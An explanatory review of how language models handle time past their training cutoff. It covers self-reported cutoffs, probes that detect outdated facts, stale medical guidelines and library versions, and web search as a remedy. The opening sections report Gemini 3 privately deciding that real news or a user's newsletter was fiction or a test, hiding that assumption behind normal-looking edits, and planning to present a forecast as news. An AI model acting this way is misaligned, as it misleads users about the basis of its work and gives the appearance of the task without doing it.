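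Alice Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue of her nonfiction newsletter about AI and described the result in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. The standing instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, which Google shows to users in lightly summarized form, the model placed the real world in 2023 or 2024, doubted that GPT-5 existed, and decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". It then returned ordinary-looking edits that did not mention any of this. The reasoning also set flow, clarity and internal consistency as the goals of the edit. An editor who treats a text as fiction has no reason to check its facts, so the assumption can do harm even when the reply looks normal.

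Three months later, the forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported the same habit in Gemini 3 Pro with search switched on. Its author asked who leads the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had called the 2026 news reports it found "alternate reality or satire". When asked about the leading language models, it reasoned that GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were fictional. After a question about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House, it concluded that its search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that it was probably taking a test. It counted the date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as further evidence. Asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the system clock was faulty, then planned to present a forecast as if it were news.

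According to the post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time and text on the supposed hypothetical. These are selected examples from one user's limited testing, so they do not show how common the problem is. The review of Gemini 3 mentions another user who saw the model doubt the date in a substantial fraction of coding sessions, sometimes after a web search.

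One simple explanation is the training data. In text gathered up to 2024, an account of events in 2026 can only be a forecast, fiction or a mistake. A model can learn this pattern in training, but it is false of nearly everything the model reads once people use it. Every developer's data has this pattern, so it does not explain why the reports center on Gemini. Blair suspects that Google trained the model on so many test-like tasks that it came to treat everything as a test. A commenter on the later post suggests that the behavior is a side effect of training against prompt injection, an attack that uses text in the input to take control of a model, often by describing a strange situation. Nobody has tested either idea.

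Another commenter proposed two remedies. The first is to train the model on a document about what being an AI model is like, similar to Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The document would explain that the model's knowledge will be months old and that search results will surprise it, as the news would surprise someone who had spent months in a cave. The second is to prepare several LoRAs (small add-on sets of weights), each trained for a different period, and switch to a new one every month.

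The year-shifting experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues gives the LoRA idea some support. For targets of 2029 and 2041, fine-tuning on shifted years brought both the model's stated year and the year implied by its verb tenses to within a year of the target. It failed on the tenses for 1988 and 2223, but a deployed model only needs to shift by a year or two. The experiment used a model with one billion weights. Neither remedy would teach a model about events after its cutoff.

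### What a date in the prompt changes

The simplest fix is to write today's date into the model's standing instructions, but how well this works depends on the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested several models on each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250, giving the year and then asking what year it was. The three largest Qwen 3.5 models they tested repeated the given year every time. Google's Gemma 3 12B did so for 99% of the years, but the larger Gemma 3 27B did so for only 30%. A chatbot could not plausibly be running in many of these years, so a low score partly reflects resistance to implausible dates.

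A date in the prompt also affects how a model describes its own knowledge. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict economic figures that were already public, and let it mark each answer as a known outcome or a prediction. GPT-5 marked 39% of its answers as known outcomes. When told to answer as of a date before the figure came out, it marked only 1% that way, but its accuracy hardly changed (76% and 75%). With the same instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked more of its answers as known outcomes, and its accuracy also stayed almost the same.

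So a date can change how a model describes an answer without changing the answer. To benefit from knowing today's date, the model has to calculate how much time has passed since its cutoff and account for that time in its answer. The calculation goes wrong if the model is wrong about its cutoff.

### Models tend to date their own cutoff too early

Pęzik and colleagues asked models for their cutoffs and listed the replies next to the developers' dates. Of the 23 models whose developers state a cutoff, six gave the same month as the developer and 17 gave an earlier one. At least nine were more than a year too early.

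Four of the six correct answers came from Meta's Llama models. GPT-4o was also right, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that, consistent with its answer, it denied knowledge of any events from November 2023 onward. Grok-4 gave a date in autumn 2023, about a year before both its stated cutoff and the drop in its test scores. Gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, nearly three years before the cutoff OpenAI states and two years before the one measured from its test scores.

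A model cannot learn its own cutoff from text written before developers chose that date, but it can learn the cutoffs of older models. GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, had a cutoff of September 2021, and the web contains many of that chatbot's answers. Gpt-oss-120b may be repeating the date from one of them. Developers can correct this in post-training or in the system prompt.

If a model's estimate of its cutoff is too early, its confidence in what it learned will be too low. Suppose someone asks Claude Sonnet 4 at the end of January 2026 who holds an office that people keep for four years on average. By Anthropic's stated cutoff, the model's knowledge is 12 months old, and 78% of the officeholders it learned about are still in office. The model itself gives April 2024 as its cutoff, which would make its knowledge 21 months old and the share 65%. Answering with 65% confidence instead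 of 78% adds about 0.02 to the expected Brier score. Ignoring the passage of time and answering with 98% confidence would add 0.04.

### Confidence falls when the question itself is about a later date

Models refuse more often when asked about events after their cutoff, but the size of the increase varies widely. In Pęzik and colleagues' news test, Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% at its last drop in accuracy, while Gemma 3 4B's rose only from 0.4% to 13%.

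Qian and colleagues found a sharper change with their economic figures. They used each model's accuracy to find where its knowledge ended, then checked how often it answered that it did not know a value.

| Model | Said it did not know, before the end of its knowledge | After the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 78% |

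GPT-5's accuracy collapsed in the third quarter of 2024, when OpenAI's stated cutoff falls, and the model stopped claiming knowledge in the same quarter. Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming to know values for seven quarters after its accuracy dropped to chance. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts, although their accuracy was barely better than chance.

GPT-5 is reliably cautious about the period after its cutoff but too cautious about the period before it. It claimed to know only 5% of the share prices in the test, but it picked the right price 59% of the time.

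Both studies asked about dated events and explicitly allowed the model to admit ignorance. A model can tell from the date in a question that an event came after its cutoff. But the date doesn't help it tell which of a hundred ministers have since left office. To do that, it needs to estimate how likely each fact is to have changed.

### Looking for expired facts inside the model

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether such an estimate exists in a model's internal numbers. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata: who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organization or owns a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. They say a fact has drifted if the holder at the model's cutoff differs from the holder in April 2026, whether or not the model ever learned the right name.

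Combining the label with the model's answer gives five "temporal knowledge states". The examples come from Llama 2 7B, which has a cutoff of September 2022.

| State | Fact drifted? | Model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Correct for the year asked | Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
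| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the recorded history | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

Across the six models, 850 answers about drifted facts named a former holder. In 454 of them, the name was already out of date at the cutoff, which fits the evidence that much of a model's knowledge is older than its stated cutoff date. Another 2,139 answers matched no recorded holder. Some of those may be correct names that the matching program missed or that Wikidata lacks.

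The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, for each model. It takes the list of numbers h that the model produces at one layer as it begins its answer, and computes

probability of drift = σ(w·h + b),

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They trained each probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, keeping all questions about one fact on the same side.

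The probe can use the year in the question as a shortcut, because most questions about drifted facts concern recent years. With all years included, the AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98. The main result therefore uses only questions about years after the cutoff. The last column shows how well token entropy performs on the same task. Token entropy is a standard measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words.

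| Model | Cutoff | Probe AUROC | Token entropy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The other ten methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness did no better, with averages between 0.49 and 0.56. An alarm triggered by high entropy missed 55% of the stale-recall answers. In 31% of those answers, the model was more confident than in its typical correct answer. When Elbadry and colleagues removed the directions in the internal numbers that predict correctness and uncertainty, the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. The models evidently represent the likelihood of drift separately from their confidence.

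### What the probe may be reading

A model trained on text up to 2022 cannot contain news of a resignation in 2024, so the probe must rely on signs that a change was likely, such as how often an office changes hands. Elbadry and colleagues tested this sign with the survival formula, using each fact's own rate of change before the cutoff. On the 92% of questions where the fact had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula reached an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe 0.91. The formula cannot rank the remaining questions, but the probe still reached 0.78 on them, so it detects more than the average rate of change. It may also use clues such as term limits or a long-serving holder, but the researchers did not isolate these.

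Some models may also have seen a little text from after the assumed cutoff. When the researchers discarded training facts whose label would change if the cutoff were up to 12 months off, the AUROC on a larger set of 18 kinds of fact fell only from 0.88 to 0.84, which shows that the probe does not need an exact cutoff date. A model could still have read about some of the changes in the test questions.

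In another check, two models with different cutoffs received the same questions about facts that had changed between those cutoffs. The older model got the higher drift score at least 97.5% of the time. Each model's probe was trained on labels based on that model's cutoff, which probably explains part of the gap.

The models themselves do not seem to act on this information, since they give outdated names with full confidence, but an outside program could use it to decide which answers to look up. Looking up 20% of the answers, chosen by the probe's score, caught 63% of the outdated facts. Choosing by the survival formula caught 49%, by entropy 45%, and at random 20%. The formula's result is good for a method that needs only a history of the office and no access to the model.

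The probe needs that access, so people who use a commercial model over the internet cannot apply it. It works less well for facts that rarely appear next to a date in text (0.78 for the quarter of facts that appear this way least often, 0.95 for the quarter that do so most often). It averaged 0.82 on kinds of fact absent from its training. The six models are also small and knew few of the answers. For every model, the most common kind of reply was a wrong name for a fact that had not changed. Whether the signal exists in models that know most of the answers remains untested.

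### Why one detector worked and another failed

Hossain and colleagues built a classifier to detect conflicts between an old and a newer name, but it did barely better than guessing. Model size cannot explain this, because the classifier also used internal numbers from models of similar size, and both studies included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The biggest difference is in the tasks. Drift is a change in the world after the cutoff, and it correlates with visible facts, such as how often a team replaces its coach. A conflict is a disagreement within the training data. Which name the model gives may depend on how many pages mentioned each person, which leaves a classifier little to generalize from.

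The labels also differ, because whether a fact has drifted is determined by dates in Wikidata, while the label for a conflict depends on small differences between a model's own probabilities and on a chosen threshold. Conflicts made up only 2% to 7% of the test questions, and the smallest model had about 60 to learn from. Scarcity alone does not explain the weaker conflict results, though. Llama 3.1 8B's conflict probe reached only 0.60 with roughly 360 conflicts, while Gemma 2 2B's drift probe reached 0.83 even though that model gave fewer than 260 wrong answers about drifted facts in total.

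Hossain and colleagues also used base models and read their state at the end of the question. Elbadry and colleagues used post-trained models and read their state after the answer had begun, when the state contains information about the name the model is giving. Running both classifiers on the same model at the same point would show how much these choices matter.

### Do newer models do better?

The evidence that newer models do better is patchy. Among Anthropic's models, the error in the self-reported cutoff fell from 19 months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9 months for Claude Sonnet 4. But xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 were both off by about 13 months, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did far worse than the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 identifies where its knowledge ends more precisely than the three other large models that Qian and colleagues tested, but all four date from 2025 or earlier. In February 2026, Gemini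 3 Pro had the correct date and a working search tool and still reasoned about the news as fiction. None of these measurements covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 3.7 Flash.

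## Which judgments go wrong, and in which direction?

Most of the tests described so far covered office-holders and news events. People also consult models about treatments, political claims and software, and they act on the answers. Newer knowledge would fix a wrong answer in these fields if the answer is stale, but not if the model never learned the subject well.

A model's wrong answers can help distinguish stale beliefs from guessing. Suppose a question has k wrong answers, one of which used to be right. A model that picks evenly among them will choose the outdated answer in 1/k of its errors. If it chooses that answer much more often, staleness is the more likely explanation.

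### Medical evidence that changed

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) took its questions from Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a medical question. Cochrane updates many of its reviews. In 2011, its review of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections concluded that large trials were still needed. The 2019 version concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk of further infections, but that the benefit may be small and bacteria may become resistant.

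The researchers used GPT-4o mini to turn 16,501 reviews into questions, each labeled supported, refuted or not enough information. The label had changed between versions of the review for 512 questions, which make up MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all of these labels by hand.

Eight models answered the 512 questions from parametric knowledge, and the researchers scored them against both the old labels and the latest ones. A model that is merely weak at medicine should do badly on both. Because the questions are the same, a higher score on the old labels suggests stale knowledge.

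| Model | F1, old labels | F1, latest labels | Recall, old labels | Recall, latest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 38.9 | 34.5 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 37.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 37.1 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 38.6 | 35.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 35.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 39.8 | 34.3 |
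| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.2 | 35.5 |

Recall is the share of questions with a given label that the model gets right. Precision is how often the model is right when it uses that label. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). The table shows averages over the three labels, on a scale of 0 to 100.

Six of the eight models had higher F1 scores on the old labels than on the latest ones, and Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. The gaps are hard to interpret because the two answer keys contain different mixtures of labels. "Not enough information" is the right answer to 237 questions in the old key and 160 in the latest. A model that always gave this answer would score 21 on the old key and 16 on the latest, while one that always answered "supported" would score 15 and 20. A tendency to favor one answer could therefore produce a gap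 of five points, and only Llama 3.3's gap is larger.

Average recall avoids this problem because giving the same answer every time scores 33.3 on both the old and the latest labels. All eight models scored above 33.3 on the old labels, and six had higher recall on the old labels than on the latest, by about 2 to 6 points. With 512 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points. The six results are also not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text.

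The models lean somewhat towards the old answers, but more of their errors happen because they are weak at the task. Most models barely beat guessing, whether they are scored against the old labels or the updated ones. Their answers matched the old label 32% to 41% of the time, while guessing among three labels would match it about 33% of the time.

Most of the latest labels date from before 2023, so the models could have learned them. Vladika and colleagues searched OLMo 2's public training data and found all the reviews there, though the titles of older reviews appeared more often. This fits the earlier evidence that there is little text about the last years before a cutoff. Adding the top result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to the prompt raised F1 on the latest labels by 3 to 16 points for the five models they tried. All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier.

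### Old guidelines against invented alternatives

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test that separates the two kinds of error more clearly. Their TempoMed-Bench has 721 multiple-choice questions, each about a difference between two versions of a clinical guideline from the same organization. One concerns rectal cancer patients whose tumor is no longer detectable after treatment intended to prepare them for surgery. Doctors can operate anyway, or they can "watch and wait", which means monitoring the patient and operating only if the cancer returns. The Spanish Society of Medical Oncology and two partner groups changed their advice:

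| Year | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 2021 | No randomized trial has confirmed the long-term cancer outcomes or the benefit for quality of life. The guideline cannot formally recommend treatment without surgery. Doctors may reserve watch-and-wait for clinical trials and for individually selected patients, after specialists from several fields have assessed the response. |
| 2025 | For patients with a well-documented complete response, watch-and-wait gives cancer outcomes comparable to those of surgery. Doctors should present it as a treatment option. |

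A model that still followed the 2021 version might not mention an option that could spare the patient an operation.

Each question names the guideline and its year, and describes a patient or clinical situation. One option follows the newer guideline, one follows the older guideline, two are plausible but made up, and one is "I don't know". If a model picked evenly among the three wrong recommendations, a third of its wrong choices would be the outdated one.

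| Model | Newer guideline | Older guideline | Inventions | Don't know | Older guideline as share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% | 3% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 17% | 3% | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 8% | 2% | 37% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54% | 18% | 6% | 15% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 25% | 14% | 6% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 23% | 19% | 0% | 55% |

The remaining replies were unusable. Outdated advice makes up 55% to 85% of each model's errors across all 14 models (last column), and the share is highest for the strongest models. GPT-5 rarely accepts an invented treatment, so most of its mistakes are outdated advice. If the pattern holds, better models will make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors will be outdated advice.

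These shares probably overstate staleness somewhat. The old recommendation was once real medical advice, while a language model wrote the invented ones, so a reader who had seen neither guideline might also find the old recommendation more convincing than the invented ones. Some questions also contain hints. In one published example, the scenario mentions that a hospital department wants out-of-tolerance alerts, and the correct option includes them. Such hints may help explain why a small model like Gemma 3 4B chose the newer guideline more often than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o also declined to answer far more questions.

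*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also found that seven models had difficulty rejecting outdated recommendations in a test with 4,290 scenarios. But Guan and colleagues note that the outdated advice there was artificial, so a model could not have learned it as something that was once true. Accepting it may show only a tendency to agree. In 53% of cases in one of Guan and colleagues' own experiments, the small medical model MedGemma 4B agreed with both the old and the new recommendation regardless of the year.

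### A slope or a step?

Guan and colleagues found that the more recent a guideline was, the less often the models chose its recommendation. The decline was roughly linear, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. This doesn't fit the survival model, under which knowledge expires only from the cutoff onward, so accuracy would stay level for older guidelines and fall for those issued after the cutoff. The researchers suspect that training text contains little about newer guidelines, as it does about other recent events.

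This makes the cutoff a poor guide to which recommendations are safe to trust. A recommendation that changed two years before the cutoff already deserves less trust than one that has stood for ten years. Accuracy may not drop sharply after the cutoff, because guidelines follow clinical trials and the training text may already contain the trial results. However, the 721 questions are spread over 19 years, an average of only 38 per year, and a straight line fitted to the yearly averages could hide a modest drop at the cutoff.

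*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reported a jump in accuracy between models with earlier and later knowledge cutoffs. The test used 363 questions about differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of a COVID-19 guideline from the Infectious Diseases Society of America. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, which have cutoffs before June 2023, scored significantly lower than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which all scored above 90%.

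The August 2021 version of *IDSA Guidelines on the Treatment and Management of Patients with COVID-19* (Bhimraj, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) included new and updated recommendations on neutralizing antibodies. The society kept updating the page, and in January 2023 it retired its recommendation on antibody treatment after the US regulator withdrew its authorization for bebtelovimab, which left no such treatment available in the country. A model that still suggested antibodies would be recommending something American patients could not get.

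The two studies' results may differ because of their subjects. People wrote an enormous amount about COVID-19 in a short time, so training data that covered the new version probably repeated its contents many times. Most guidelines get far less attention. This would also explain why GPT-5 scored above 90% on the COVID-19 questions but only 71% on TempoMed-Bench.

The workshop paper attributes the difference to the dates of the training data, but the models that did badly were also older and generally weaker. GPT-4o did about as well as the much stronger GPT-5, which is some evidence that the dates matter, although a difference between the two may not show when scores are near the top of the scale. We also cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the weaker models gave the 2021 advice or some other wrong answer.

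### Fact-checking claims from before and after the cutoff

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison for news claims. It collected about 6,000 claims from fact-checking websites and existing datasets and asked seven models to call each one true, false or unknown. To measure the effect of the cutoff, it compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025, using the same dates for every model even though the models' cutoffs differ.

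| Model | F1, before 2024 → 2025 | Correlation with the truth | Answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 → 64 | 0.47 → 0.29 | 6% → 9% |
| GPT-4o | 70 → 49 | 0.41 → −0.02 | 8% → 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70 → 54 | 0.40 → 0.09 | 8% → 19% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 69 → 52 | 0.38 → 0.18 | 7% → 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68 → 45 | 0.36 → −0.07 | 8% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66 → 49 | 0.33 → 0.00 | 11% → 29% |
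| Qwen-Plus | 65 → 52 | 0.30 → 0.04 | 11% → 21% |

The correlation is 1 for perfect judgments and 0 for guesses. For four of the seven models, it fell to between −0.07 and 0.04 on the 2025 claims, so their verdicts contained almost no information. These models answered "unknown" more often, but still gave a verdict most of the time.

A correlation of zero does not show the direction of the errors. A model that guesses at random scores about zero, and so does one that calls every recent claim false because the events are missing from its training data. Counting errors separately for true and false claims would distinguish the two, since the second model gets the true claims wrong and the false ones right. Yang and colleagues do not report this breakdown, so their results show that accuracy fell after the cutoff but not whether the models tended to call recent claims false.

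With web search, GPT-4o's F1 on the whole collection rose from 65 to 84 and Moonshot-V1's from 64 to 87, but the true gain is probably smaller. To save money, the researchers repeated the test only on claims the models had first misjudged, so a misleading search result could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Search corrected only 53% of GPT-4o's errors and 60% of Moonshot-V1's.

### Outdated functions in generated code

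Programmers build on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. When a library's maintainers replace a function, they usually first mark the old one as deprecated, meaning it still works but programmers should stop using it. They may remove it later. In the machine learning library PyTorch, for example, torch.linalg.svd replaced torch.svd. Public code contains years of examples of the old function, and a model learns from all of them.

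Both recent studies of the problem cite an earlier one by Wang and others. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier study found deprecated functions in 25% to 38% of cases across eight Python libraries. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives that study's figure for GPT-3.5 as 37.4% of library calls. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

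A program can be up to date without using the function that replaced a deprecated one. Liu and colleagues show five attempts by a model to complete the same piece of code, which checks whether an object is close to its goal. One used the deprecated torch.norm, one used its replacement, and three solved the problem with other functions. They also tried to make three small models forget deprecated functions. This was much harder for functions deprecated after a model's cutoff, perhaps because the training text didn't yet contain any advice against using them.

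Ashik and colleagues counted outdated code separately from other mistakes. They selected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and described each one in the prompt, then asked 11 models for an example of correct use. The code used the changed function in 75% of cases on average, and only 43% of that code ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%.

When the code did not follow the change described in the prompt, it used the old function in only 16% of cases. In 42% it left out the required function, and another large group of failures involved calls to functions that do not exist. Most of the failures were therefore due to the models' limited ability rather than outdated knowledge. The description must have prevented some uses of the old function, so their share would probably be higher for a programmer who did not know about the change. The models,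 among them CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, are also old and mostly small.

### Outdated versions with current models

There is good evidence about current models' choices of library versions, but not about their use of individual functions. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks to two coding agents (models that can edit files and run commands by themselves). One agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The tasks never mentioned a library, so the agents chose both the library and its version. The researchers called a choice stale if it did not lead to the latest release.

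Claude Opus 5.5 chose a stale version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%). The rate depended heavily on the system that supplied the packages. On GitHub Actions, a service for running automated jobs, both agents wrote the version from memory, and all 30 of each agent's runs were stale. They typically wrote version 4 of a common component when version 7 was available. With PyPI and npm, the main package systems for Python and JavaScript, neither agent had a stale run, mostly because the installation commands look up the latest release.

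An agent with outdated knowledge can still produce up-to-date code if one of its tools looks up the version. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash once saw the latest release of a database connector and chose a much older one "for predictability". Both agents also sometimes picked an older release because other parts of the program needed it, so choosing an old version is not always a sign of a stale belief.

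Old versions can contain security holes that a later release has fixed. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a program that checks each version against the official package list and blocks outdated ones. With it, the agents switched to the latest release in 93% and 96% of the runs that had started with a stale version.

### Estimates of AI progress

No published study seems to have measured how far language models understate current AI capabilities, so the expectation that they do rests on reasoning.

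AI capabilities are rising, so the scores a model learned in training are likely to be too low by the time someone asks about them. Similarly, when a statement such as "no system can yet do this" goes out of date, it always underestimates what AI can do.

The text is also behind on the day it appears. Ashik and colleagues published in April 2026, but the newest models they tested came out in January 2025. A model trained on their paper would learn about "LLMs" from systems that were already 15 months old. If a capability doubles every d months, the knowledge age is t months and the text lags by ℓ months, the current level exceeds the learned one by a factor of

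2^((t + ℓ)/d).

Suppose a capability doubles every year, the training text lags a year behind it, and the knowledge age is six months. The true level is then about 2.8 times what the model learned. Correcting for knowledge age alone would give a factor of only 1.4.

Models might also err in the opposite direction and overstate what AI can do, because their training text includes advertising and forecasts that promised too much. One user reported that Gemini 3 Pro took newer language models for fictional ones, which is consistent with understating AI's abilities, but this is a single anecdote. Researchers could test the question properly by asking models, without search, for today's best results on well-known benchmarks, and scoring the answers against both the best results at the cutoff and the current ones.

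### Comparing the directions

The evidence is strongest for errors in which models give an answer that used to be correct. On TempoMed-Bench, models picked the old recommendation far more often than invented alternatives, and coding agents kept choosing old versions when the new ones weren't looked up. Results on MedChangeQA show the same tendency, but only slightly.

Models can also err in the opposite direction, by applying newer knowledge to questions about the past. Guan and colleagues also asked what the older guideline had recommended, naming its year, and accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the newer guidelines. One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist and signs of diabetes. She does not have obesity under the 2022 Korean guideline, because her index is below 25, but she does under the 2024 version. A model that applies the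 2024 rule to a question about 2022 gets the diagnosis wrong, which matters to anyone interpreting old patient records.

The evidence that models lean towards "this has not happened" is much weaker. It comes mainly from the reports about Gemini 3, since the fact-checking results do not show a direction. In medicine, this error can look the same as an error towards the former state. The old label for 237 of the 512 questions in MedChangeQA was "not enough information", so a stale answer is often that evidence is lacking, which is also the answer a cautious model gives.

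Denying a recent event is a mistake in reasoning as well as a gap in knowledge. If a claimed event is dated after all of a model's training text was written, the model has no memory of it whether or not it happened. By Bayes' rule, the missing memory should leave the event's probability unchanged, and the model should judge the claim by how often such things happen.

Stale figures for growing quantities are too low almost by definition, but the studies here measured this only for version numbers, which normally rise. In all three runs of one task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote version 5.11.4 of the testing library JUnit Jupiter when the latest was 6.1.3. This confirms the direction of the error but doesn't show how far off a model would be on a population, a running total or a benchmark score.

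## When does searching the web correct a stale belief?

A quick search would have shown DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that JUnit Jupiter had reached version 6.1.3. Most chatbots and coding agents can now search the web, so a stale belief does not have to end up in the answer. But five things have to go right:

1. The system decides to search.
2. It writes a query that is not tied to an old year or a false premise.
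3. The search finds a page that is itself current.
4. The model follows that page where it contradicts the weights.
5. The model carries the new fact through the rest of its answer.

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

so about 41% of the stale beliefs survive.

The multiplication is exact if each 90% is the success rate among cases that got through the earlier steps. If the rates were instead measured separately on all questions, it is valid if failures at different steps are independent. The share of questions answered correctly could be as high as 90%, if the same tenth failed at every step, or as low as 50%, if no question failed at more than one. The true figure in this example would probably be above 59%, because failures tend to overlap. For instance, an obscure local office is both harder to search for and less likely to have a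 current page.

### How often the whole chain works

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The latest version reports tests from August 2026. In one setup, the models could search up to twice, but the prompt did not encourage them to. In a second setup, a program ran a Google search for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

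| Model | Searched | Correct | Correct with Google results always supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 66% | 88% |

Every answer given without a search was wrong. Two annotators also sorted failed searches by cause: a poor query, a poor source, or a failure to use good information. For GPT-5 mini, these figures give a rough success rate for each step:

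0.875 (searched) × 0.90 (query) × 0.89 (source) × 0.97 (used the text) ≈ 0.68.

The last factor covers steps 4 and 5 together. No step is bad on its own, but almost a third of the answers are wrong. The questions were also fairly easy. Kale chose facts that one or two searches should find and used words such as "currently" that hint a search is needed.

Giving the models the Google results raised accuracy by 19 to 25 points. The models had skipped the search on only 6% to 13% of questions, so better queries or better sources must account for much of the gain. Both changed at once, so it is unclear which mattered more.

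Chatbots do better on news when the question is precise. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports in six languages and tested six chatbots on them in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. With search switched off, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 points. In a one-day comparison, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower without the answer options.

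Results looked much worse in another audit, by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers on elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This figure is not comparable with a score for picking one fact from five options, because an open answer may make a dozen claims, any of which can be wrong.

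Few of the errors in the BBC test clearly came from stale information. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 27 of 1,497 errors (1.8%) to confused timeframes or outdated information. They consider this an undercount, because such confusion often occurred in answers they had already classed as relying on the wrong source.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT's answer included "That didn't happen." The AI search engine Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that the claim came from misinformation. The AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

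Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the training data for the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its staff had asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the fault was in how ChatGPT determines when to search. The center called the failure "a product defect" because AI companies advertise live search as the way to keep answers current.

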